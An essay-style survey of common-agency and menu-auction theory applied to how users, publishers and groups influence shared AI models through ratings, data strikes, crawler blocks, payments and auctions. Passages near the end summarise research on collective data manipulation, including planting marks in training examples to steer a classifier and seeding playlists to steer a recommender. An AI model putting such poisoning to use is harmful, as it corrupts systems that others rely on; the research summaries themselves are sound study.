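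Now suppose that two people each have an income of 16 and can pay each other freely. One prefers A by 1 unit and the other prefers B by 1 unit. If A is in place, the person who prefers B would pay at most 7 to switch, but the other would need at least 9 to agree. If B is in place, the roles are reversed. Both actions are therefore Pareto efficient, and this remains true if one person cares slightly more than the other. If utility were quasilinear and a dollar mattered equally to both, only the action favored by the person who cared more would be efficient, however small the difference.

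Dixit and colleagues compare this with the Coase theorem, the idea that people who bargain freely will use resources the same way no matter who owns them at first. The theorem also requires that people's wealth not affect their choices. Without quasilinear utility, the efficient action and the division of the gains depend on each other, so one cannot work out the action first and divide the gains afterwards.

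### Why lobbies may lose by lobbying

Dixit and colleagues apply their theorem to taxes. In their model, a government can tax or subsidize what people buy and what firms produce, and it can also give or take fixed sums, known as lump-sum transfers. Taxes on goods waste some of the economy's potential by changing what people buy and what firms make. Lump-sum transfers avoid this waste because nobody can change the amount by behaving differently. Since the equilibrium is efficient, the government uses only lump-sum transfers, even to reward lobbies.

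When two or more lobbies compete, the government takes the whole gain (Proposition 5). The outcome is the same as if the government could move money directly from the public budget into its own political fund.

For an example, take three people with an income of 12 each and a government that wants to maximize

√(income 1) + √(income 2) + √(income 3) + √(political fund)

The government cannot put public money into the political fund, which has to come from contributions. The table shows how the total of 36 ends up:

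| | No lobbying | Only person 1 lobbies | Persons 1 and 2 lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 12 | 27 | 9 |
| Person 2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Person 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Political fund | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A lobby with no competitors keeps 27, because it only has to leave the government as well off as it would be without any lobbying. This assumes that the lobby can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the two sides negotiated, they would share the gain.

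With two lobbies, persons 1 and 2, the government can take 3 from person 3, give each lobby 1.5, and receive 4.5 from each. If person 1 stops contributing, the government takes back the 1.5, taxes person 1 another 3, and gives the resulting 4.5 to person 2. Person 2's truthful schedule returns every extra dollar as a contribution, so the political fund still holds 9, and person 1 still has 9. Neither lobby can harm the government by leaving, so neither has any bargaining power.

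Dixit and colleagues call this a prisoners' dilemma. Both lobbies would be better off if neither lobbied, since each would keep 12. But either could raise its income to 27 by being the only one to lobby.

They suggest that lobbies might escape by agreeing in advance to a rule that confines the government to wasteful policies, such as production subsidies. Each increase in a subsidy wastes more than the last, so if one lobby withdraws, the government can no longer replace its contributions without loss by giving more to another. Because the government then needs every lobby, each can keep some of the gain. The total gain is smaller, but the lobbies may get more of it. In an earlier theory by the economist Gary Becker, by contrast, pressure groups all favor efficient policies because they can get the same results with less effort.

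Dixit and colleagues present the idea only as a possibility, and a different model of negotiation gives the opposite result. *A Bargaining Theory of Inefficient Redistribution Policies* (Drazen and Limão, 2008) models a government that bargains with lobbies after the limits on policy are set. In this model, restricting efficient policies again shrinks the total gain but strengthens the government's bargaining position. Which side would want the wasteful rule therefore depends on whether lobbies make the offers or both sides negotiate.

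Lobbies can also end up paying too little. The 1997 model assumes that each principal cares only about its own payment. Boultzis (2020), in *Truthful Equilibria in Generalized Common Agency Models*, considers principals who also care about one another's payments. In one example, an action is worth $1 to each of two principals, and each gains $2 for every dollar the other pays. If both pay $1, both principals and the agent end up with $2. But each principal would rather let the other pay, and if neither pays, the principals get $1 each and the agent gets nothing. This game has no efficient equilibrium, but it would have one if each principal gained only 50 cents from the other's dollar. Boultzis proves more generally that truthful equilibria remain efficient if these side effects are small enough.

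### Budget limits and ties

The last step of the efficiency proof depends on how the agent breaks ties. When a principal offers *d*ᵢ for action *b*, the agent may be indifferent between *b* and another action. Dixit and colleagues let the principal decide which of these equally good options the agent takes. This assumption is usually harmless, since the principal could break the tie by offering a cent more, but a principal that is already paying all it can is unable to do that.

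*Menu auctions with non-transferable utilities and budget constraints* (Ko, 2011) shows that such a game may have no equilibrium. In an example with two principals, each can pay at most 2. Action A is worth 6 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, while action B is worth 1 to principal 1 and 6 to principal 2. The agent cares only about money. Each principal offers 2 for its preferred action, so the agent is indifferent. If the agent chooses A, the tie-breaking assumption implies that principal 2 could have obtained B for the same 2, so A is not an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out B.

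Ko solves this by changing the definition of equilibrium. A principal counts as able to obtain a better outcome only if it would be paying less than its limit, and so could add a little to break the tie. With this change, both A and B are equilibria in the example. Ko describes the principals as cautious because a principal with no money to spare will not change its offers in the hope that the agent happens to choose the right action.

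With the new definition, every game of this kind has a truthful equilibrium, and all truthful equilibria are coalition-proof, but they may no longer be fully efficient. In another of Ko's examples, principal 1 gets 6 from either action. Principal 2 gets 6 from A and 1 from B, and the agent gets 0 from A and 2 from B. Principal 2 offers its whole budget of 2 for A, which only makes the agent indifferent. The agent may then choose B, which leaves principal 2 with 1 instead of 4 and benefits nobody. Principal 1 could make the agent prefer A by offering one cent, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

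Only a weaker kind of efficiency still holds, in which no alternative would make everyone better off at once. Ko shows that full Pareto efficiency returns if the principals have "deep pockets", meaning that each would rather get the action it likes least and pay nothing than get the action it likes most and pay its limit. Boultzis points out that Dixit and colleagues make a similar assumption by setting the limit at the point where a principal has only enough left to subsist.

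Whether this is reasonable depends on how much money people have and how much they care. With the square-root formula, someone with an income of 16 who prefers an action by 5 units would give up all 16 and still come out ahead. Someone with an income of 100 and the same preference would pay at most 75. Budget limits therefore affect poor people with strong preferences first, and their offers understate how much they care even more than the table above suggests. The law can also limit payments, as it does for campaign contributions in the United States. Ko adds that lobbies often reward politicians with support at elections instead of money, which is also limited.

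Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the new definition. Ko (2017), in *A Note on Budget Constraints and Outside Options in Common Agency*, finds that Bernheim and Whinston's main results all no longer hold when budgets are limited. A truthful equilibrium may not exist, and one that does may not be coalition-proof.

A carefully designed auction can do better. *An Efficient and General Ascending Menu Auction under Budget Constraints* (Yang and Yu, 2024) describes one that always reaches a fully Pareto-efficient result, even when bidders have strict budgets. But its bidders buy separate items for themselves, whereas principals in common agency are all affected by the same action.

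## What is lost when influence cannot be handed over

In the efficiency proof by Dixit and colleagues, a payment has to cost the principal something, please the agent and depend on what the agent does. Users of an AI model mostly offer ratings and data instead.

### Going through the proof with ratings and data

Principals limit what they offer because paying costs them money. Steelmakers who gain 10 from a tariff would rather go without it than pay 11.

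No rating is too high in this sense, because giving an answer five stars takes the same click as giving it three. A user who mildly prefers short answers loses nothing by giving them five stars, and a user who badly needs them can't rate them any higher. Without a point at which a rating becomes too high, there is no truthful offer, so the proof fails at its first step. Hiring professional raters doesn't help, because a comparison takes them about the same time whichever answer they choose.

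Unlike a truthful payment, the sacrifice a party makes by sharing data doesn't measure how much the outcome is worth to it. A hospital that shares patient records takes a legal risk, and a law firm that shares its contracts may help its competitors. These risks depend on what is in the files and have little to do with how strongly their owner feels about the model's behavior. A hospital with mild views may give up a lot, while a blogger with strong views and nothing to hide gives up almost nothing.

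The proof also needs an agent that prefers larger offers to smaller ones. Ratings may not meet this requirement, because the agent here is a company together with the model it trains. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot, who can press and hold on an answer and select "Love". The developers fitted a reward model to a million examples, duplicating loved answers until they made up 10% of the data. They used it alongside a reward model for helpfulness, based on experts' comparisons, and another for safety.

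The training algorithm in this system makes answers with higher predicted Love more likely, and in that sense it prefers more Love to less. The company's interest is different, since its developers found that the Love model was biased against safety and that filtering the data reduced the bias only slightly. A company whose model gives a dangerous answer that somebody loves gets nothing in return for the harm, whereas a government that adopts a harmful policy for money at least gets the money. One could fix this step of the proof by treating the algorithm as the agent, but "efficient for the principals and the agent" would then count a reward score as if it were somebody's welfare.

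Data is a better thing for users to trade, since companies clearly want it. But once a company has trained on a user's conversations, those conversations give it no further reason to please that user.

Ratings most resemble payments in that both can be conditional, since a rater can consistently favor one kind of answer. The model receives the reward after writing the answer, whereas the agent in a menu auction knows in advance what each action will earn. This difference probably matters little over many rounds of training.

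Besides conditional offers, the last step of the proof requires that a principal who would prefer another action be able to obtain it by offering more. A rater who already gives top marks can't offer more. In this respect, a rating scale works like a budget limit that everyone reaches at once. Ko's examples showed that payments can also lead to an inefficient outcome when a principal has spent its whole budget.

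A large publisher may be able to negotiate a contract that makes access to its data conditional, but ordinary users cannot. Someone who lets a company train on their conversations hands over the data before knowing how the next model will behave.

### An example with two behaviors

In a made-up example, a developer has to choose between behaviors X and Y and doesn't mind which. User 1 gains 10 from X, while users 2 and 3 gain 2 each from Y. A dollar matters equally to all of them.

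If the users can pay the developer, users 2 and 3 each offer 2 for Y in the truthful equilibrium. User 1 matches their total by offering 4 for X, and the developer chooses X. User 1 pays 4 and keeps 6.

Now suppose they can only rate each behavior from 1 to 5, and the developer adds up the ratings. The table shows what happens if people rate in proportion to their gains, with 5 standing for a gain of 10, and if everyone gives only 1s and 5s.

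| | X, proportional | Y, proportional | X, extreme | Y, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| User 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 5 |
| User 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4.6** | **7** | **11** |

Proportional ratings would lead to X, the behavior with the larger total gain. But user 2 alone can change the result by giving Y a 5, which raises Y's total to 7.8. User 1 can't counter this, having already given the highest rating. People may well rate this way. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) notes that users of online rating systems may give extreme feedback to pull the overall rating toward their own view.

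Comparisons between two answers give the same result even when no user exaggerates. Two of the three users choose Y, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives Y a score about 0.7 points higher than X's. The gap would be the same if X were worth 1,000 to user 1.

Without transfers, Y is Pareto efficient, because switching to X would hurt users 2 and 3. But Y doesn't maximize surplus, since it produces a total gain of 4 instead of 10. If the users could pay one another, user 1 could give the others 3 each to accept X, and all three would be better off than with Y. The ratings therefore left the group with 6 fewer units of surplus than payments would have secured.

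Users 2 and 3 may not regret this, because ratings leave them with 2 each and the menu auction leaves them with nothing. The losers are user 1, who would have kept 6 in the auction, and the developer, who would have collected 4. Ratings also cause no loss when the majority has more at stake. If X were worth only 3 to user 1, payments and ratings would both lead to Y.

### Threats in place of payments

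People who cannot pay an agent may still be able to hurt it. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018) study two groups that reward or punish a person who belongs to both, for example for attending a rally for or against a referendum. Rewarding and punishing both require effort from the groups.

Madsen and Prat (2026) model a case closer to that of people with no money to offer. Their principals can only threaten punishments, and carrying one out means a loss for the principal too. The paper is about geopolitics, so its principals are more like rival powers than chatbot users. With two principals, the agent's policy tilts toward the more powerful one.

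Power can outweigh what is at stake. Suppose an agent has to choose between X and Y and doesn't care which. Principal 1 wants X and can do up to 3 units of harm to the agent, while principal 2 wants Y and can do up to 2. If principal 1 threatens all 3 units of harm unless the agent chooses X, principal 2 can't make a large enough threat to change the agent's choice. The agent chooses X, and neither principal has to punish it.

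This reasoning doesn't depend on what X and Y are worth. The agent would choose X even if X were worth 1 to principal 1 and Y were worth 10 to principal 2. With payments, principal 1 would have dropped out once the price passed 1. A principal loses money when a payment works, but loses something by making a threat only if the threat fails and has to be carried out. So as long as the agent believes the threat, principal 1 has no reason to hold back, even if it cares little about X. Free ratings have the same defect, but they favor the larger group rather than the stronger party.

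Madsen and Prat find that the parties again get the surplus-maximizing policy if they can also make transfers without friction. In the case above, principal 2 could pay principal 1, say, 3 to withdraw its threat. The agent would then choose Y, leaving principal 1 with 3 instead of 1 and principal 2 with 7 instead of nothing. Power would still affect who pays whom, but not whether the agent chooses X or Y.

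Transaction costs undo part of this. In an example by Madsen and Prat, a policy of 5 falls to 5(1 − *t*) when threats are weak, where *t* is the transaction cost. The same expression arises in a simple model with payments alone. Suppose that each unit of some action is worth 5 to the principals together, and that the agent's cost of supplying a little more equals the amount it already supplies. If the principals pay 5 per unit, the agent supplies 5 units. If a share *t* of every payment is lost, the agent receives only 5(1 − *t*) per unit, so it supplies 5(1 − *t*) units. With a loss of 20%, it supplies 4 units.

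### Data strikes

The obvious threat for users is to stop supplying data. *Data Leverage* (2020) defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that an organization has less to train and run its technology on. Like the punishments in the geopolitical model, a strike can hurt both the agent and the strikers. Strikers can state a demand and promise to resume supplying data if the company meets it.

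In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated such campaigns against a film recommender. They used two datasets, one of a million ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users and one of 20 million ratings. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system, and measured how many of the films people liked appeared near the top of their recommendations. The strikers, whose ratings were removed, kept using the system, but it could offer them only the films with the highest average ratings. In a second set of simulations, users boycotted the system by leaving altogether.

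In the smaller dataset, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked when it had everyone's data. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, and a boycott by 30% reduced it to 53.9%. Almost all of the boycott's effect comes from the users' absence, since the figure would fall to about 54% if 30% of users left and the rest got equally good recommendations.

A 30% strike removed about half of the advantage that personalized recommendations had over a list of the films with the highest average ratings. The whole advantage was only 1.4 percentage points, which is why the strike's effect looks small. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a lot of money, and cite an estimate that personalization brings Netflix $1 billion in revenue.

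The results for the larger dataset are less encouraging for strikers. The same share of users removed 37% of the benefit of personalization, but most of that loss fell on the strikers themselves. The users who did not strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. Matching that 25.4% loss would have required 77% of users to strike. With so many ratings, the remaining users' data already contained most of the patterns in the strikers' data.

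A strike would probably hurt a language model even less. A film recommender needs a person's viewing history before it can personalize anything, but a language model can answer a question from someone who has never contributed to its training. Strikers would therefore have to rely mainly on making the model worse for everyone, an effect that weakened as the dataset grew.

The size of the simulated strikes is also optimistic. Vincent and colleagues consider 30% participation realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had chosen or avoided products for political reasons, but those consumers had not all joined the same campaign at the same time.

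Smaller groups can do more damage by striking together, but mostly to people like themselves. When half of the women in the dataset went on strike, the system's performance fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. For users under 18, the effect on other members of the group was nine times the effect on outsiders. A company that depends on one group of customers might take a strike by that group seriously. But strikers who want a system to serve their group better would first have to make it serve the group worse, and a company that cares little about the group may not respond.

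Withholding feedback can backfire even more directly. In the earlier example with extreme ratings, Y beats X by 11 to 7. If user 1 stops rating in protest, Y's lead grows to 10 to 2. The developer loses some information, and the remaining ratings more strongly favor the behavior that user 1 dislikes.

### When publishers withdraw

Many website owners have joined something like a data strike without coordinating with each other. Since 2023, they have blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web, by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much this could hurt a language model. They trained one model on a large collection of educational web pages and another on the same collection without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. The second collection had 8%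 less text.

The two models did about equally well on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, averaging 42.5% for the full collection and 42.8% for the reduced one. When Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers, to see what would happen if the whole industry withdrew, the average was 42.6%.

One reason is that other sites republish articles, and those copies remain available even when a newspaper refuses access to its own pages. Before the filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a long passage with material from the *New York Times* website. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, and many of those matches came from sites that had republished the articles.

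Specialized knowledge was harder to replace. When the researchers continued training a model that had seen only permitted text, adding the blocked medical sites noticeably improved its medical knowledge. Models trained without the blocked sites also did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead them.

Both models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and each scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. The experiment could therefore have missed differences that would appear in a much larger model. Still, it makes it plausible that a few medical publishers have something to threaten with, because their material is hard to find elsewhere, and that hardly any individual newspaper does.

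The lobbying model of Dixit and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In that model, a lobby has no bargaining power if the government can replace its contributions at no cost by dealing with another lobby. Data contributors are in the same position when others can supply the same facts. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about publishers, who may have little bargaining power if AI companies can do without licenses. Better estimates of what data is worth would help the two sides negotiate, but they would not make contributors harder to replace.

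Contributors could make themselves harder to replace by acting together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes a broad coalition of unions, online communities, firms and others who produce information. To judge an offer, members would need a reasonable estimate of what their data is worth. They would also need assurance from regulators that bargaining together does not violate antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from agreeing on prices.

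Blocking a crawler puts little pressure on a company if the block is unconditional. The usual robots.txt entry keeps the company out however its model behaves, so the company gains nothing by changing the model. The block also works only if developers respect it. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers also applied the blocks retroactively, removing text they had collected from sites that later opted out. Someone who has already handed over data depends on this kind of goodwill, unless the law gives them a right to have it deleted.

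### Leaving the service

Users can also stop using a model, in which case the company loses customers as well as data. After OpenAI agreed to work with the Pentagon, 295% more Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on February 28, 2026 than on the day before, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026). Claude, whose maker Anthropic had declined a partnership with the Pentagon, gained users.

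*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 3 that OpenAI was amending the contract and that its chief executive had called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". The timing is consistent with pressure from departing users, but also with pressure from the public criticism OpenAI faced. A percentage increase in deletions also doesn't show how many people left. The protest did not stop the app's growth for long, if at all. *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the app had a billion monthly users by June.

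This was a dispute about a contract, whereas a customer who leaves because the model's answers are too long sends a much less clear message. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports from payment-card data that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Switching is evidently easy, so a threat to leave is believable. But when so many customers leave anyway, a company will struggle to tell which of them were protesting, and about what.

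Leaving has the same drawback as a rating strike. The company loses the feedback of the people who disliked the model, and those who stay have more influence over the next one. A principal that withdraws its money from a menu auction loses influence too, but it keeps the money and can spend it elsewhere.

### Changing the data

Some groups can influence a system more effectively by altering the data they supply, so that it learns what they want, than by withholding it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) tested this on a model that the music service Deezer had used to recommend songs to millions of people. Fans who wanted to promote a new song placed it at chosen points in their playlists. With as few as 60 playlists, they could get the model to recommend the song up to 25 times as often as expected from its share of the training data. The playlists remained pleasant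 to listen to, so the fans gave up very little.

The fans change what the company's system learns without offering the company anything or threatening it, and the company need not agree or even notice. A small group that cares a lot can therefore get its way without money, which user 1 could not do with ratings on a fixed scale. But the method is just as easy for a group that cares only a little, and success depends on finding a good technique before anyone else uses it.

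When several groups use the same technique, group size matters again. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes groups that edit their data to influence a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories. Each group tries to get a certain kind of input assigned to the category the group has chosen. Its chance of success rises with its share of the data and falls when other people's data links the same kind of input to a different category.

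Suppose two groups supply 6% and 4% of a classifier's training data. Both add the same unusual mark to all their examples, but the larger group labels them "approve" and the smaller one labels them "reject". If the mark is rare elsewhere, the classifier learns to approve whatever carries it. The smaller group loses even if the decision matters ten times as much to its members. If both groups want the same label, each makes the other more likely to succeed.

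Battiloro and colleagues confirmed that their guarantees held for classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census data. These results suggest how opposing groups might affect a language model, but they do not predict the outcome, because language models learn in a more complicated way.

Groups also have to get their members to make the right changes. In experiments in *Sync or Sink* (2025), poor coordination could reduce a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. Few people seem to be attempting data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to damage a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that few of the actions Reddit communities discussed for resisting AI involved data poisoning.

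## The case for charging people for influence over a shared model

In the example with two behaviors, ratings led to Y, although user 1 would have gained 10 from X and the other two users gained only 2 each from Y. One remedy is to reintroduce payments. People would report what each behavior is worth to them, the developer would train the model with the largest total value, and anyone whose report changed the result would pay for the change.

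*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular needs. Its example is a company that sells fine-tuning to groups with similar values but different priorities, such as a firm's departments or a city's hospitals. A separate model for each group would cost too much, so the groups share one.

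### Why groups exaggerate when influence is free

Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible answer. Scores can't be negative, and each group's best answer gets a 1. (In another version, each group's scores add up to 1.) The value of a language model to a member of the group is the average score of the answers it writes. The company then looks for the model that maximizes

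*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … − (penalty for moving away from the initial model)

where *w*ᵢ is the size of group *i* and *v*ᵢ is the model's value to each member. A group's utility is its total value minus what it pays, so it is quasilinear.

The limit on scores stops a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its scores by ten, but the group can still widen the differences between its scores.

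Suppose that two groups of one person each share a model that starts out giving short and long answers equally often. Group 1 values short answers at 1 and long ones at 0.5, and group 2 the reverse. With the penalty that RLHF usually uses, the best model writes each answer with a probability proportional to

(initial probability) × *e*^(total score / *λ*)

where *λ* is the weight of the penalty, here 0.455. If both groups are honest, each kind of answer has a total score of 1.5, and the model doesn't change. If group 1 gives long answers a 0 instead of 0.5, short answers become three times as likely as long ones. Group 1's value rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and group 2's falls to 0.625.

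Sun and colleagues prove that this kind of lie nearly always works when influence is free. Their Theorem 4.2 covers groups that prefer some answers to others but score even the worst above zero. Such a group always gains by reporting its worst score as slightly lower, whatever the other groups report. Theorem 4.3 covers groups whose worst score is already zero. They can usually gain by adjusting the scores in between, if the penalty is smooth and a technical condition holds, which Sun and colleagues consider very likely. Neither theorem covers the crudest lie, overstating the group's size.

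### Charging for the loss to others

A VCG payment, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each party for the loss its report causes the others. Without user 1, the developer would choose Y and users 2 and 3 would gain 2 each, but with user 1 it chooses X and they gain nothing. User 1 therefore pays 4 and has a net gain of 6. Users 2 and 3 pay nothing, since the developer would choose X even if either of them were absent.

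User 1 also paid 4 in the menu auction, but there it had to work out what the others would offer. Here it only has to report its own gain. If it claimed 100 instead of 10, it would still pay 4, and if it claimed 3, it would lose X.

User 2 could still get Y by claiming to gain 9 from it. But user 1 would then lose its gain of 10 and user 3 would gain only 2, so user 2 would pay 8 for something worth 2 to it. A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. VCG payments are strategyproof when utility is quasilinear.

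Sun and colleagues adapt the charge to training. The company adds up the other groups' values and subtracts the penalty, once for the model it would have trained without group *i* and once for the model it actually trains. Group *i* pays the difference. In the example with short and long answers, the charge removes the reward for lying:

| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 scores long answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
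| Share of short answers | 50% | 75% |
| Value to group 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Value to group 2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Group 1's charge | 0.065 | 0.250 |
| **Group 1's value after the charge** | **0.685** | **0.625** |

The charge encourages honest reporting because a group's value minus its payment equals the company's whole objective minus an amount the group can't affect. The group therefore wants the company to maximize the true objective, which the company can only do if the group reports both its size and its scores honestly. The charge is never negative, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it.

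The company has little freedom to charge anything else. Sun and colleagues prove that, for the usual penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the company gave a group a discount, the group would get it even if it reported no preference and owed nothing, so the company would be paying the group to take part. A surcharge is possible, but it could leave a group that gains very little worse off than if it had not taken part.

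The company also has to work with imperfect copies of what groups want. If its version of a group's reward model is off by at most *ε* on every answer, the group can gain at most 2*wε* by lying about its scores. For a group of 100 people (*w* = 100) and an error of 0.01, the most it can gain is 2, while the model could be worth up to 100 to the group. Few groups would bother to work out a profitable lie for so little. But the limit is this low only if the error is small for every possible answer, which is hard to achieve with a reward model.

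Units are a further difficulty. Sun and colleagues subtract money from scores, so each score has to stand for an amount of money, which scores fitted to ordinary comparisons don't do. And because every group's best answer gets a score of 1, a small group that cares ten times as much per person can only express this by reporting ten times its actual size. With the charge in place, that would be its best report, so the reported size works as a bid.

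### What the experiments add

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on Meta's language model Llama-2 7B in two tasks. In the first, they prepared the model as an assistant using the Anthropic-HH dataset, and one group wanted harmless answers while the other wanted funny ones. In the second, the model summarized Reddit posts from the Summarize-from-Feedback dataset, and the groups cared about quality and faithfulness. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

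The researchers trained one model for each reward model, mixed the two trained models in various proportions, and chose the best mixture for each set of reports, because retraining for every possible report would have taken too much computation. Group 1 could get a mixture it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its wishes differed from the other group's, but once the charge was applied, honest reporting was the best option in every case.

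They also ran simulations with three groups that cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. The table shows what happens when the first group doubles its reported size:

| True group sizes | First group's report | Its value | Its value after the charge | Total value for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Honest | 2.66 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Doubled | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Honest | 1.05 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
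| 4, 5, 3 | Doubled | 3.54 | −1.83 | 4.68 |

The experiments involved no real groups or payments. The theory also guarantees that honesty is optimal when the company picks the best model from a fixed list, so this result was certain in advance. The experiments are more useful for measuring how tempting and harmful lying can be without charges. Lying makes little difference in the first setting, but in the second it more than triples the first group's value and reduces the total value by about a third.

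### Auctions for generated text

Payments can also influence a single piece of text while a model writes it, without further training. The two best-known designs are for advertising.

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction for each token, the word or part of a word that a language model adds at each step. Every advertiser supplies its own language model and a single bid. In the simplest version, the auction averages the models' probabilities for each possible next token, weighted by bid. If an airline bids 3 and its model would certainly write "Alpha" next, and a resort bids 1 and its model would certainly write "Beta", the next word has a 75% chance of being "Alpha".

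An advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same token. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Alpha" if the airline's share of the bids is at least that large. If the number is 0.6, the airline needed to bid only 1.5 against the resort's bid of 1, so it pays 1.5. If the number is 0.8, the airline needed to bid 4 but bid less, so the auction writes "Beta" and the airline pays nothing.

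Under this design, a higher bid never moves the probabilities away from those the advertiser wants, and an advertiser pays more only when the probabilities move closer to them. The only assumption about preferences is that an advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if each probability in the first set is closer to the advertiser's preferred value than its counterpart in the second, and on the same side of that value. But since the auction has no information about how much a text is worth to anyone, it can't guarantee the largest surplus. It also takes the advertisers' models as given, because Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from misreporting one.

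*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, by Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, shows sample texts from a modified version of Google's Bard, with an airline and a resort bidding for influence over an ad. Under an averaging rule, the ad covered both companies when the airline's share of the bids was between 40% and 75%. At 25%, the text mentioned only the resort.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, point out that a single later word can ruin what an advertiser has already bought. An airline might pay for most of a sentence about cheap flights and then lose the bidding for the brand name. They also consider the token auction easy to manipulate if advertisers can misreport their models. In their own auction, MOSAIC, advertisers bid on whole replies:

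1. A language model writes several candidate replies to a user's question, with short descriptions of the advertisers in its instructions.
2. Each advertiser reports what each reply is worth to it.
3. The auction picks a reply at random. A reply has better odds if its total reported value is high and if an ordinary, helpful model would be likely to write it.
4. Each advertiser pays an amount that depends on how far its report changed the odds.

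Like Sun and colleagues, Soumalias and colleagues aim to maximize total value minus a penalty for departing from the ordinary model. They don't use VCG payments because these make honesty optimal only if the auction finds the exact best result, and a handful of candidates gives only an approximation. Their own payments make honesty optimal however few candidates there are.

For example, suppose a reply that names an advertiser's brand is worth 1 to the advertiser and has a 20% chance of appearing without its bid. With a penalty weight of 1, reporting that value honestly raises the chance to 40%, and the advertiser's expected gain after paying is about 0.30, compared with 0.20 if it doesn't bid. If it claims that the reply is worth 2, the chance rises to 65%, but the payment rises by more than the expected benefit, so the expected gain falls to about 0.17.

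As the number of candidate replies grows, MOSAIC's choices approach the best possible balance between the advertisers' values and the penalty. In tests with 50 questions, 25 runs of each and two invented advertisers, 20 candidates were nearly enough to reach that balance. The extra computation equaled that of about five ordinary replies. MOSAIC doesn't guarantee that every advertiser gains by its standard measure, because some may dislike every candidate, but an advertiser that dislikes none of them never has an expected loss.

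The user who asked the question does not bid. The user's interests count only through the penalty, and the platform sets its size.

Shared training also has the problem with approximate results, because real training never finds exactly the best model. Groups may therefore still be able to profit by lying under a VCG charge based on the outcome. A company could avoid this by training a set of models and then asking groups to report what each one is worth to them, much as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments.

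### Is it practical to charge?

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) write in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that payments are "often impractical in real-world applications". They propose a method without payments, but they also prove that strategyproof methods of that kind can do *k* times worse than the best model when there are *k* raters.

They don't explain what makes payments impractical, but computation is one obstacle. To find out what would have happened without each group, the company has to train the model once more for every group. This might be possible for five hospitals, but not for a billion users. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

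- The company can compare the final model with versions it saved during training. This needs no extra training, but a group's report influences which versions exist, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.
- It can train the comparison models only briefly. Honesty remains optimal in theory, but the charge can become negative, in which case the company pays the group.

People may also find it hard to assign a value to every possible answer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses this for dividing resources, using a version of VCG in which participants give preference feedback instead of exact values.

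Laboratories already pay professional raters, but paying people to be honest is different from charging them for the losses their wishes impose on others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists have long known ways to pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes a design for crowdsourced fine-tuning in which workers who report honestly get more influence or more money over time. But a rater who earns a bonus for honestly preferring X still hasn't shown that X is worth more than 4.

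Collusion is a more serious problem. If users 2 and 3 both claim to gain 20 from Y, the developer chooses Y and neither of them pays anything, because either claim alone would have beaten user 1's 10. Strategyproofness protects only against people who lie on their own. Someone with two accounts could do the same without a partner. In a menu auction, users 2 and 3 would have to pay whatever they offered for Y, so false claims would be expensive.

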